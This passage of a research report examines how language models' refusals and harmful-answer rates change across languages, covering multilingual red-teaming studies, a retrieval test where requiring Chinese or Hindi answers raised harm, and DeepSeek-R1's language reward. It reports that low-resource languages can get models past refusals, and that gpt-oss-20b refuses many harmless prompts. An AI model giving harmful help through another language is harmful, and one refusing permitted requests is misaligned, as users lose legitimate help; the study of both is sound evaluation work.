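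The fidelity tables also don't show which language the model switched to. Some of the replies counted as failures on Slovak prompts may have been in Czech, or in Slovak that the detection software misidentified as Czech. Such detection errors probably explain little of the drop, because Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% in Slovak on the same prompts.

### Does the larger model keep the language because it is larger?

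The official Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals intact, replied in the prompt's language 99.8% of the time, so 8 billion parameters are enough, at least for Llama 3.1 and these languages. The near-perfect fidelity of the 70B versions is therefore not strong evidence that size matters, even though both models supposedly belong to one family.

The two starting points were community models, which different people may have altered in different ways. NeuralDaredevil-8B seems to derive from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. In the Language Confusion Benchmark, Llama 3 8B switched languages far more than Llama 3.1 8B, so NeuralDaredevil's origin could explain part of the gap. The larger model may still withstand retraining better, but this experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the starting model.

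Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran the test on seven models as their developers released them, all with open weights:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 3.9% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 8.8% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 1.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 3.2% | 99.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 30.0% | 95.8% |
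| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 11.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 11.2% | 95.9% |

Size has some effect within the Qwen family, where the 14B model replied in Polish 98% of the time and the 7B model 79%. Across families, size predicts very little. Mistral Small has three times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but answered only 60% of Slovenian prompts in Slovenian, while the Llama model answered all of them in Slovenian. Small open-weight models can keep to the user's language even on harmful prompts, where having learned to refuse in English might make them switch.

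### The model that refuses in English

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the safest model in the table, with an attack success rate of at most 1.9% in every language, but it is by far the least likely to reply in the language of the prompt. It refuses almost every harmful prompt with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Excluding English prompts, its average fidelity is under 10%.

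The fixed English refusal is probably a habit from safety training, since weak language skills don't explain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 79% to 81% on a translated multiple-choice knowledge test in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than writing, but a model that understands German this well could surely write a one-line refusal in it. The model's fidelity was also lower in German (1%) than in Czech (24%) or Polish (15%), the opposite of what weak language skills would produce.

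In a test of harm, refusing in a fixed English sentence counts as a success. A fraudster who writes in Slovak gets no usable help and has little claim to a polite explanation in Slovak. Many people who speak no English would still recognise "sorry". Because the sentence is always the same, a company could also have its software detect it and show a stored translation without retraining the model.

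Harmful prompts can come from people at risk as well as from fraudsters. In each language, 100 of RefusEU's 1,400 test prompts concern self-harm. A suicidal person who writes in Slovak and gets eight words of English may not know whether the system has refused, failed to understand or broken down, yet the reply still counts as safe in the test. Storing a translation of the fixed sentence would correct the language, but the reply would still offer no other help or safe alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) includes both in its classification of the parts of a refusal. A safe alternative might be steps to secure one's own account, for a user who wanted to hack someone else's.

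The larger problem is that RefusEU's safety test has only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested for this in up to 60 languages by pairing harmful prompts with harmless versions that changed only the dangerous phrases. On two sets of these prompts, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the translated harmful versions but refused 32% and 45% of the harmless ones.

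Those rates probably overstate how often the model refuses harmless prompts. Human raters agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. In the worst case, every prompt refused in the set with the 32% refusal rate deserved refusal. The comparison between models is more reliable. On the same set, Qwen3.5-27B was just as resistant to the translated harmful prompts but refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones, about a ninth as many. So gpt-oss-20b refuses far more than it needs to for that level of safety.

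Stock refusals in training data may contribute to this kind of caution. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated refusal sentences from the reasons that follow them and found that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. A model trained that way might react to the word "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. It is unclear whether this happened with gpt-oss-20b, since OpenAI hasn't published the refusal data.

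Even when a model agrees to help, safety training can make its answers worse, and more so outside English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open-weight models with versions whose safety training had been undone. A judge model chose the more helpful answer from each pair of replies to harmless prompts that sound sensitive. In most of the non-English languages, it chose the version without safety training more often than it did in English. On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models answered, but with less practical detail. Neither attack success nor language fidelity would detect this, so a full report also needs to measure how helpful the replies to harmless requests are.

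The 1% is therefore a fair harm score for OpenAI's model, but it is poor evidence that the model serves people well in twelve languages. It would look much less impressive beside the 17% language fidelity.

### Would enforcing fidelity make a small model less safe?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that keeping to the user's language is generally good but that "explicitly enforcing it can reduce safety in smaller models". None of their runs enforced it. They didn't reward replies in the user's language during training or compare a model with and without an instruction to use that language. Their models differed in language fidelity for other reasons.

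Some of those models fit the claim well. The version trained only on French answered 7.6% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and gave harmful answers to 1.9%. The version trained only on Italian answered 78.6% in Slovak and gave harmful answers to 25.3%, and training only on Portuguese gave almost the same results.

The English-only models' results support the same conclusion. The 70B version answered every Slovenian prompt in Slovenian, and 19.8% of its answers were harmful. The 8B version replied in Slovenian 44% of the time, and its attack success rate was 2.1%. Perhaps the larger model stayed in a language that its refusal training had barely covered, while the smaller one often switched to English, in which it had learned to refuse. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also found that safety knowledge from high-resource languages does not transfer reliably to lower-resource ones unless training includes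 them. If that is right, forcing the 8B model to answer in Slovenian could raise its attack success rate.

Other results count against a general trade-off. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model trained on everything except English beat the English-only model on both measures, with 64% fidelity against 49% and an attack success rate of 2.9% against 3.3%. If fidelity itself made the model less safe, the twelve single-language versions (counting English) should also show a steady link between the two measures. They don't. The correlation between fidelity and attack success across these versions, calculated from the paper's tables, changes from one prompt language to the next:

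| Prompt language | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Slovak | 0.66 |
| Latvian | 0.38 |
| Lithuanian | 0.12 |
| Slovenian | 0.01 |
| Czech | −0.14 |
| Polish | −0.36 |

A positive value means that more faithful versions were more harmful. With only twelve versions per language, just the Slovak value is large enough to be unlikely by chance. Even that is less convincing because it is the largest of six values, and one of six is more likely to be large by chance than a single value.

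A model can also switch languages and still give a harmful answer. After training on Latvian alone, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 33% of Polish prompts but replied in Polish to only 19.2%, so at least about 14% of its replies were harmful and in another language. Training on Lithuanian had a similar effect.

The claim is best read as a hypothesis about models whose safety training is mostly in English. Researchers could easily test it by adding pairs like Dicta-LM's to RefusEU, with a Slovak refusal preferred over an English one, and checking whether harm rises along with fidelity. Better fidelity doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities. In *TLPO*, retraining raised the share of replies that passed a language check from 96.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed about the same. Those tests don't measure harm, though. A later experiment on retrieval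 comes closer, because the researchers told models which language to answer in and counted harmful answers.

### Answering through English

A small model could also answer in English, with a translator handling the user's language. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with EuroLLM-9B, an open-weight model that covers all twelve languages. EuroLLM translated each request into English, the Llama model answered in English, and EuroLLM translated the answer back. If the last step works, the user gets a reply in the right language, even one the Llama model may write badly, such as Latvian.

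The evaluation used 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, giving an opinion or writing a polite request. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness (whether it did the task as instructed). Translation improved both scores in the lower-resource languages for the 8B models, even the official Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B models gained little.

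In the lower-resource languages, the official 8B model averaged 2.5 for fluency and 2.7 for correctness without translation, compared with 3.8 and 4.0 for the official 70B model. Refusal training lowered the 8B starting model's correctness from 2.1 to 1.7 when the training covered all twelve languages, and to 1.1, close to the lowest possible score, when it was only in English.

These scores also suggest that the English-only model seems safe partly because it is incompetent, as Canada's institute suspected of the agents in Farsi. A model that can barely complete a harmless request in Latvian would struggle to write useful instructions for a crime.

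The quality scores may not be fully reliable. For the 8B model trained without English, the fluency and correctness tables give identical values for all six high-resource languages, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The judge also had to rate fluency in the language of the task, so it might have given a low score to an otherwise good English reply to a Latvian request. In that case, part of the gain from translation came from delivering the answer in Latvian, which still benefits the user but isn't evidence that the model reasons better in English.

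The paper reports no attack success rate with translation, though translation might help the official 8B model most. That model gave harmful answers to 35% of Latvian prompts and under 1% of English ones. If translation preserved the meaning of a harmful request, the model would process it in English, where its refusals work best, and the user would get the refusal in Latvian. But a translator might soften a threat or lose the slang that reveals what the user wants, and then the model could answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

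Translation also adds two steps to every reply and requires a second model slightly larger than the first. It would be riskier for agents, which may need to pass a name to a tool exactly as the user wrote it. It is still a sensible option for a Latvian-language chat service that can only run an 8B model, provided someone first tests it on harmful prompts as well as polite requests.

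## The 2026 retrieval test: requiring an answer in Chinese or Hindi

Krasnodębska and colleagues warned that enforcing the user's language could make smaller models less safe, but they never told a model which language to use. Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy of the National University of Singapore tested such an instruction in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, published in October 2026. They gave ten models harmful requests along with web pages and counted the harmful answers. In one part of the test, they also specified the language of the answer.

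### How the test worked

The 296 requests cover topics such as cybercrime, disinformation, harassment and copyright. Each is paired with the address of a web page that would help with it. The three researchers took the pairs from a set they built for an earlier paper, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), which found that web pages can lead agents to give unsafe answers even when the pages are about safety.

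The model sees the request and the page's address, and decides whether to open the page with a tool. Under its standing instructions, it must first consider whether the request is appropriate and safe. If it opens the page, it receives a stored copy and writes an answer. A model can therefore stop a harmful request by declining to open the page or by refusing to help after reading it.

The test uses English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and changes one thing at a time:

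| What changes | Request | Page | Instruction about the answer's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request language | any of the seven | English | none |
| Page language | English | Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili | none |
| Required response language | English | Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili | answer in English, or in the page's language |

Most multilingual tests change the language of several parts of a task at once, which makes it hard to tell which part causes a problem. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on ordinary tasks in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the answer. The language of the answer affected performance most.

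For the safety test, let $\theta$ stand for a combination of request, page and required response languages. Let $c = 1$ if the model opens the page, $h = 1$ if its answer is harmful, and $s = 1$ if the answer received a usable grade. The two measures are

$$\text{AR}(\theta) = P(c = 1 \mid \theta), \qquad \text{HR}(\theta) = P(h = 1 \mid c = 1,\ s = 1,\ \theta)$$

The admission rate (AR) is how often the model opens the page. The post-admission harm rate (HR) is how often the answer is harmful when the model has opened the page. If a model opens the page in 40 of 100 requests and gives a harmful answer in 20 of those 40, its admission rate is 40% and its harm rate is 50%, though only 20 of the 100 requests led to harm.

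GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. A 3 can mean the model offered related content without any precautions, so some answers counted as harmful would give an attacker little practical help.

Four of the models are small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two are mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The four closed-weight models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

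### Changing the language of the request

On average, the ten models opened the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. For the closed models, the rate rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a harmless one to summarise the page, the closed models opened about 95% of pages in both languages. So the closed models were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English.

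This part of the test also provided some new evidence on language fidelity, because Nawal and colleagues recorded how often models answered in English. The table leaves out Igbo and Haitian Creole because the researchers' language-identification software doesn't cover them.

| Models | Chinese requests | Hindi requests | Swahili requests | Lao requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight (3–14B) | 46.1% in English | 62.8% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
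| Mid-sized open-weight (27–31B) | 14.4% | 3.2% | 29.7% | 3.2% |
| Closed-weight | 7.3% | 4.3% | 16.6% | 27.6% |

The small models switched to English far more often than the rest, but the mid-sized open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones. This fits the claim that large closed models keep to the user's language and small open ones don't, but only as far as size is concerned. Even the effect of size is uncertain, because the small models are also from an older generation than the mid-sized ones. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, almost never switched in RefusEU, so the English page and English instructions may have caused some of the switching here.

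In the closed models, the rate of harm after opening the page rose from 46.5% for English requests to 67.2% for Chinese and Hindi ones. In the small models, it fell from 64.3% for English to 58.4% for Chinese and Hindi, and to 52.7% for the four lower-resource languages. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the small models were safer outside English.

Translating a request changes the language the model has to understand and, usually, the language it writes in. The other two parts of the test help to separate these effects. When only the page was in another language, the closed models still answered in English about 95% of the time or more, and harm didn't consistently rise. The remaining part keeps the request in English and adds an instruction to answer in another language.

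### Changing the language of the answer

For a fair comparison, the researchers looked at matched calls, in which the same model opened the page for the same request and gave a gradable answer under both instructions. The four closed models had 1,448 matched calls. Their answers were harmful 50.3% of the time when the instruction required English and 57.4% of the time when it required the page's language.

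The published totals are enough to fill in the four possible outcomes:

| | Harmful in the page's language | Not harmful in the page's language |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful in English** | 648 | 80 |
| **Not harmful in English** | 183 | 537 |

The instruction made no difference for most requests. The answer became harmful in 183 cases and stopped being harmful in 80, a net increase of 103 harmful answers, or 7.1 percentage points.

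That average hides a large difference between languages:

| Models | Chinese and Hindi, English required | Chinese and Hindi, page's language required | Igbo and Swahili, English required | Igbo and Swahili, page's language required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight | 51.9% | 64.2% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Mid-sized open-weight | 53.8% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Small open-weight | 81.4% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 65.4% |

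In the closed models, harm rose by 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi, with a 95% interval of 9.2 to 15.5. The 1.4-point rise in Igbo and Swahili could easily be due to chance. That figure includes GPT-4.1, whose harm fell by 21.7 points in Swahili. Without GPT-4.1, harm in Igbo and Swahili rose by 9.2 points.

Enforcing a language raised harm in the larger models and left it unchanged or lowered it in the small ones, the reverse of what Krasnodębska and colleagues expected. The mid-sized open-weight models had almost the same increase in harm in Chinese and Hindi as the closed ones, though most of it came from Qwen3.5-27B in Chinese. The small models showed no clear change in Chinese and Hindi and a large fall in Igbo and Swahili, mainly from Qwen2.5-3B.

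To check for bias in the judge, the researchers translated all 1,448 answers from the page-language runs into English and had GPT-4o grade them again. The harm rate was 56.3% instead of 57.4%, so the language of the text explains about one of the seven percentage points. Native speakers also graded 400 answers each in English, Chinese and Hindi, one person per language, and gave the same score as GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them. No native speaker checked the grades in Igbo or Swahili.

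### Why the answers became more harmful

Part of the explanation is that the closed models refused less often in Chinese and Hindi. Refusals fell from 35.6% to 27.8% of matched answers in Chinese and from 36.6% to 26.6% in Hindi. They rose in Igbo and in Swahili, where they went from 30.6% to 48.3%. Of the 183 answers that became harmful, 95 had been refusals in English.

Across all four languages, Nawal and colleagues attribute only 36 of the net 103 extra harmful answers, about a third, to lost refusals. The share is probably larger in Chinese and Hindi, where refusals became less common. Another 36 come from lost language deflections, in which a model declines because of difficulty with the language and not because the request is harmful. For example, a model required to answer in English sometimes declined because the page was in Chinese, but read the page and helped when required to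 answer in Chinese. The English instruction had prevented harm in these cases, but not through any safeguard.

The pooled figure also doesn't show which kinds of harm account for the increase in Chinese and Hindi. Eighty of the 296 requests ask for copyrighted text, and models opened pages for those requests far more readily than for the others. The published admission rates imply that just over half of the pages the closed models opened in English were for copyright requests. If the increase in Chinese and Hindi comes mostly from copyright requests, it is much less worrying than the same increase for weapons or fraud.

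Comparing only matched calls also leaves out a benefit of requiring the page's language. The model sees the instruction before it decides whether to open the page, and the closed models gave only 1,602 gradable answers when the page's language was required, compared with 1,914 when English was. They probably opened fewer pages. Across all gradable answers, 43.5% were harmful with English required and 57.4% with the page's language required. Those are about 830 and 920 harmful answers from 4,736 attempts each, or 17.6% and 19.4%. A harmful request was therefore only about two percentage points more likely to end in a harmful answer with the page's language required than with English, even though answers were clearly more harmful once a model had opened the page.

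However, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found in *IndicSafeEval* that requiring models to answer harmful Punjabi requests in English raised the share of harmful answers from 68.9% to 82.2%. They suspect that models seem safer in some languages partly because they write those languages badly. The same may be true of the small models in the Singapore test.

### What 100 harmless answers contain

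GPT-4o labelled an answer non-harmful whenever it found no harmful help in it. A firm refusal and a page of nonsense therefore got the same label. To separate them, the researchers had another judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort the non-harmful answers into four groups:

- refusals, including warnings and safe alternatives
- language deflections
- unusable answers, which are too generic, mistaken or incoherent to do what the request asked
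- answers that GPT-5.4 mini considered at least partly harmful after all

For the small models, they audited 200 non-harmful answers from the runs that required Chinese or Hindi:

| Outcome | Chinese | Hindi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50.5% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| Language deflection | 8.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% |
| Unusable answer | 28.4% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| At least partly harmful | 12.6% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

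An ordinary harm score counts all of these answers in the model's favour. Out of every 100, the model refused in 40. In another 17 or 18, it declined because of the language, and might have helped if the page or the answer had been in English. Another 34 were useless, and the other 8 or 9 were arguably harmful. So 51 or 52 were harmless because of a language problem or a failed answer.

That figure could be too high. Half of the 34 unusable answers were generic: they stayed on topic but gave no usable steps. A model may write that way to avoid helping. If those 17 don't count as failures, language deflections and unusable answers together fall from 51.5% to 34.5%. No human checked GPT-5.4 mini's labels either, so the exact split is less certain than the general pattern.

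When Chinese or Hindi was required, 72.3% of the small models' answers were harmful, so the 100 non-harmful answers come from a total of about 360. The 40 refusals are 11% of that total. A tester who counted every non-harmful answer as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 28%, two and a half times the actual rate.

By contrast, most of the other models' non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi were refusals. The share was 77% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi for the closed models, and 79% and 71% for the mid-sized open-weight models. In Igbo, refusals made up 9% of the small models' non-harmful answers, and 70% of the answers were unusable.

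The small models' apparent gain in safety came from requests that they didn't understand. In a separate check, the researchers gave each model the translated requests without a page and asked it to summarise in English what the user wanted. The small models got the goal right for 99% of English requests, 94% of Chinese, 82% of Hindi, 44% of Swahili and 10% of Igbo. The researchers then compared these results with the harm labels from the request-language test, excluding copyright requests. When a small model had understood a request in one of the four lower-resource languages, its harm rate was 71.0%, compared with 67.9% for the same requests in English. When it hadn't understood, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English.

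### Inability in other safety tests

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests, 25 of them about copyrighted text, in six languages. The model reproduced English song lyrics when asked but failed to do so in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting those failures as safe answers would have made the model look safer in Yoruba, so Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests. On the other 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and seven in Yoruba. That is weak evidence of a safety gap, because the seven were labelled by machine and no Yoruba speaker has checked them.

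Better evidence on Yoruba comes from Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, because native speakers labelled the replies. For each reply they recorded whether it was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. An English reply to a Yoruba prompt counted as understanding if it addressed the content. Three of the six models show how differently a harm score can arise:

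| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |

Annotators labelled about 120 replies for each model and language. Qwen3-32B gave only one harmful reply in Yoruba, the lowest harm rate of any model, but it understood only around ten of the prompts, too few to judge its safety in that language. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful replies to 28%, twice its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly every Yoruba prompt and refused more than half of them, so poor Yoruba doesn't explain its low harm rate.

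The comprehension measure can also understate what a model understands, because a stock refusal gives an annotator no sign that the model understood the prompt. GPT-4o Mini surely understood more than half of the English prompts, but it refused 47% of them. A low comprehension rate is therefore good evidence of inability only when refusals are also rare, as they were for Qwen3-32B in Yoruba.

Larger and newer models are affected too. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on harmful prompts in English and African languages. The average share of harmful answers barely changed, from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, and answers that were neither harmful nor a refusal rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Akinode and colleagues call these answers "deflected", but most of them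 missed the point, so they are closer to the unusable answers in the Singapore test than to language deflection. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their share rose from 22% to 44%.

Those averages use labels from a judge model, GPT-4.1, which agreed with the majority of native speakers only 65% of the time (80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic). Refusals probably did fall, since the drop appears in most of the models, but differences of a few points between languages mean little.

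Two other papers interpret low harm rates with the same caution. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but also more unrelated text and gibberish. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) attributes small models' low harm rates in Swahili to a "capability deficit", because the models often couldn't write coherent Swahili.

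### What enforcing fidelity would cost

The response-language test is the best available evidence on enforcement, but its requests were in English, so it doesn't reproduce the situation of a Hindi speaker who writes in Hindi and gets an answer in English. Users rarely write in English and have to accept an answer in Hindi, and a model might treat that combination differently from an ordinary conversation in Hindi.

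The request-language test is closer to ordinary use, because the closed models mostly answered in the language of the request. On requests that they accepted in both languages, harm was 22 points higher in Chinese than in English and 19 points higher in Hindi. Those increases are larger than the 12 points from the response language, but they combine the effects of reading a language and writing it. A direct test would keep the request in Hindi and require a Hindi answer in one run and an English answer in another. The Punjabi experiment by Mondal and colleagues comes close to this design and found more harm in English, though it covers only one type of request. gpt-oss-20b would be useful to include because it refuses nearly everything in English.

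The Singapore results also don't show whether closed weights make a model safer or less safe, because the models differ in too many other ways, as in the joint agent test. Nawal and colleagues use weight access only to name the groups. Results differed widely even between the two mid-sized models, which both have open weights and about 30 billion parameters. When the pages were in Chinese and the answers had to be in English, 16% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers were harmful, compared with 78% of Gemma 4 31B's.

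Model B's Swahili results left open whether stopping a model from switching languages would remove its safe replies. The closed models' results make that a realistic concern for a model that writes good Hindi but refuses less reliably in it. Requiring such a model to answer in Hindi will give some users harmful answers that it would have withheld in English. But the weakness already affected every conversation in which the model happened to stay in Hindi. Enforcing Hindi helps testers because the resulting score, though worse, is more accurate. The sensible response is to train the model to refuse in Hindi before release, rather than rely on switching that protects users only when it happens to occur.

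Requiring a model that writes poor Hindi to answer in Hindi may lower its harm score without making it safer. Canada's institute expected that kind of advantage to shrink as the agents' Farsi improved, and something similar may have happened with xAI's Grok in Amharic. On a set of locally written prompts in *TukaBench*, answers that were neither harmful nor refusals fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Better comprehension led mostly to more refusals, but also to some more harmful answers. Across all languages combined, Grok 4.3 was considerably less harmful than Grok 3, so better language skills don't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

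Testers can look for this problem before a new version reveals it. Anyanwu and colleagues recommend reporting comprehension next to any harm score. *TukaBench* also includes 100 harmless prompts in each language, which provide an easy check. If a model also gives irrelevant answers to these, it probably has a language problem, however low its harm score.

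## DeepSeek-R1: whether the reasoning must be in the user's language too

A model can reason in English or Chinese and still give a Swahili speaker a good answer in Swahili. It has kept to the user's language only if the reasoning trace doesn't count. The best-known attempt to control the language of a trace comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning model began to mix languages during training.

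### DeepSeek's language reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek rewarded attempts for reaching a correct answer and for marking off the reasoning properly. The language of the reasoning didn't affect the reward, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese while reasoning through a single problem.

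For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{Num}(\text{Words}_{\text{target}})}{\text{Num}(\text{Words})}$$

A Chinese trace of 1,000 words that includes 50 English ones earns 0.95, which DeepSeek adds directly to the other rewards.

The effect depends on how training compares attempts. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and gave answer $i$, with total reward $r_i$, the advantage

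$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a correct answer earns one point and all the answers are properly formatted, then, leaving out the format points, a correct answer with a fully Chinese trace gets 2.0, a correct answer with an 80% Chinese trace gets 1.8, and a wrong answer with a fully Chinese trace gets 1.0. Correctness still matters much more than language. But if all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only by language, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences. From such questions the model learns only to keep to one language.

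DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this loss because the reward "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable".

This is evidence of a small drop in performance in a 7-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek doesn't report the same comparison, with and without the language reward, for R1 itself. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on an American mathematics competition (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on a Chinese one (78.8% against 88.1%), but the two models differ in much more than the language reward. The reward also didn't solve the problem for languages other than English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning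 in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, lists as a limitation that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in one of these other languages.

### Why training for correct answers leads to mixing

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to models at different stages of training. Ordinary chat models, which learn from people's examples and preferences, seldom mixed languages. Most models that had learned by reinforcement from correct answers mixed much more:

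| Model | Kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reinforcement | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement, no language reward | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
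| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement, with language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they had the models always choose the most probable token. But the reward is based on word counts, and by that measure R1 did better, with less than half as much non-Chinese text. R1-Zero rarely switched but then stayed in the other language for a long time, while R1 used many short English phrases. A tester who counts traces containing any English would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one who counts words.

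Some of the mixing is useful. The English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues tracked another model during reinforcement learning and found that its mixed-language answers were correct more often than its single-language ones, so training made mixing increasingly common.

To test whether mixing languages helps, the researchers blocked all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems in 500. On fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, however, the model did better when it could write only Chinese, probably because most such problems in its training data were in Chinese. The block is also stricter than a reader would ask for, because it forbids English technical terms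 in an otherwise Chinese sentence. Losing those terms may account for part of the 5.6-point drop, so a rule that allowed them might reduce accuracy less.

### Forcing the trace into the user's language

Chinese is one of the two languages these models handle best. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models in eleven languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Four of the models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and two are from the Skywork-OR1 series. The 370 questions range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

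They first simply told each model which language to think in. Then they began the trace for it with a sentence in that language, meaning "By request, I will start thinking in" the language concerned. The model continues from that sentence and usually stays in its language. These are the results on the competition problems, averaged over the eleven languages:

| Model | Trace in requested language, told | Same, trace begun for it | Accuracy, told | Accuracy, trace begun for it |
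|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% | 84.1% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. This is true in relative terms, since both 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third of their correct answers and the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%. But the largest drop in percentage points, 15.2, was in a 32B model. The loss depends more clearly on the difficulty of the problems. On school arithmetic, no model lost more than seven points, and the 32B R1-Distill gained 1.5.

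Models that didn't follow the instruction sometimes used a language other than English. R1-Distill 32B thought in Chinese about 80% of the time when told to think in Japanese about Japanese competition problems. When told to think in Swahili about Swahili problems, it used Swahili for 25% of the traces and English for the rest.

After retraining on only 100 worked solutions per language, R1-Distill 7B reasoned in Thai and Telugu almost every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy still fell. Using 250 solutions per language recovered little of the lost accuracy.

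A partly English trace can also make a model look better at reasoning in another language than it is. *ExpLang* (2026) proposes correcting for this by excluding traces in the wrong language or counting them as errors. These are also two of the options for scoring Model B's mismatched Swahili replies.

### Newer models

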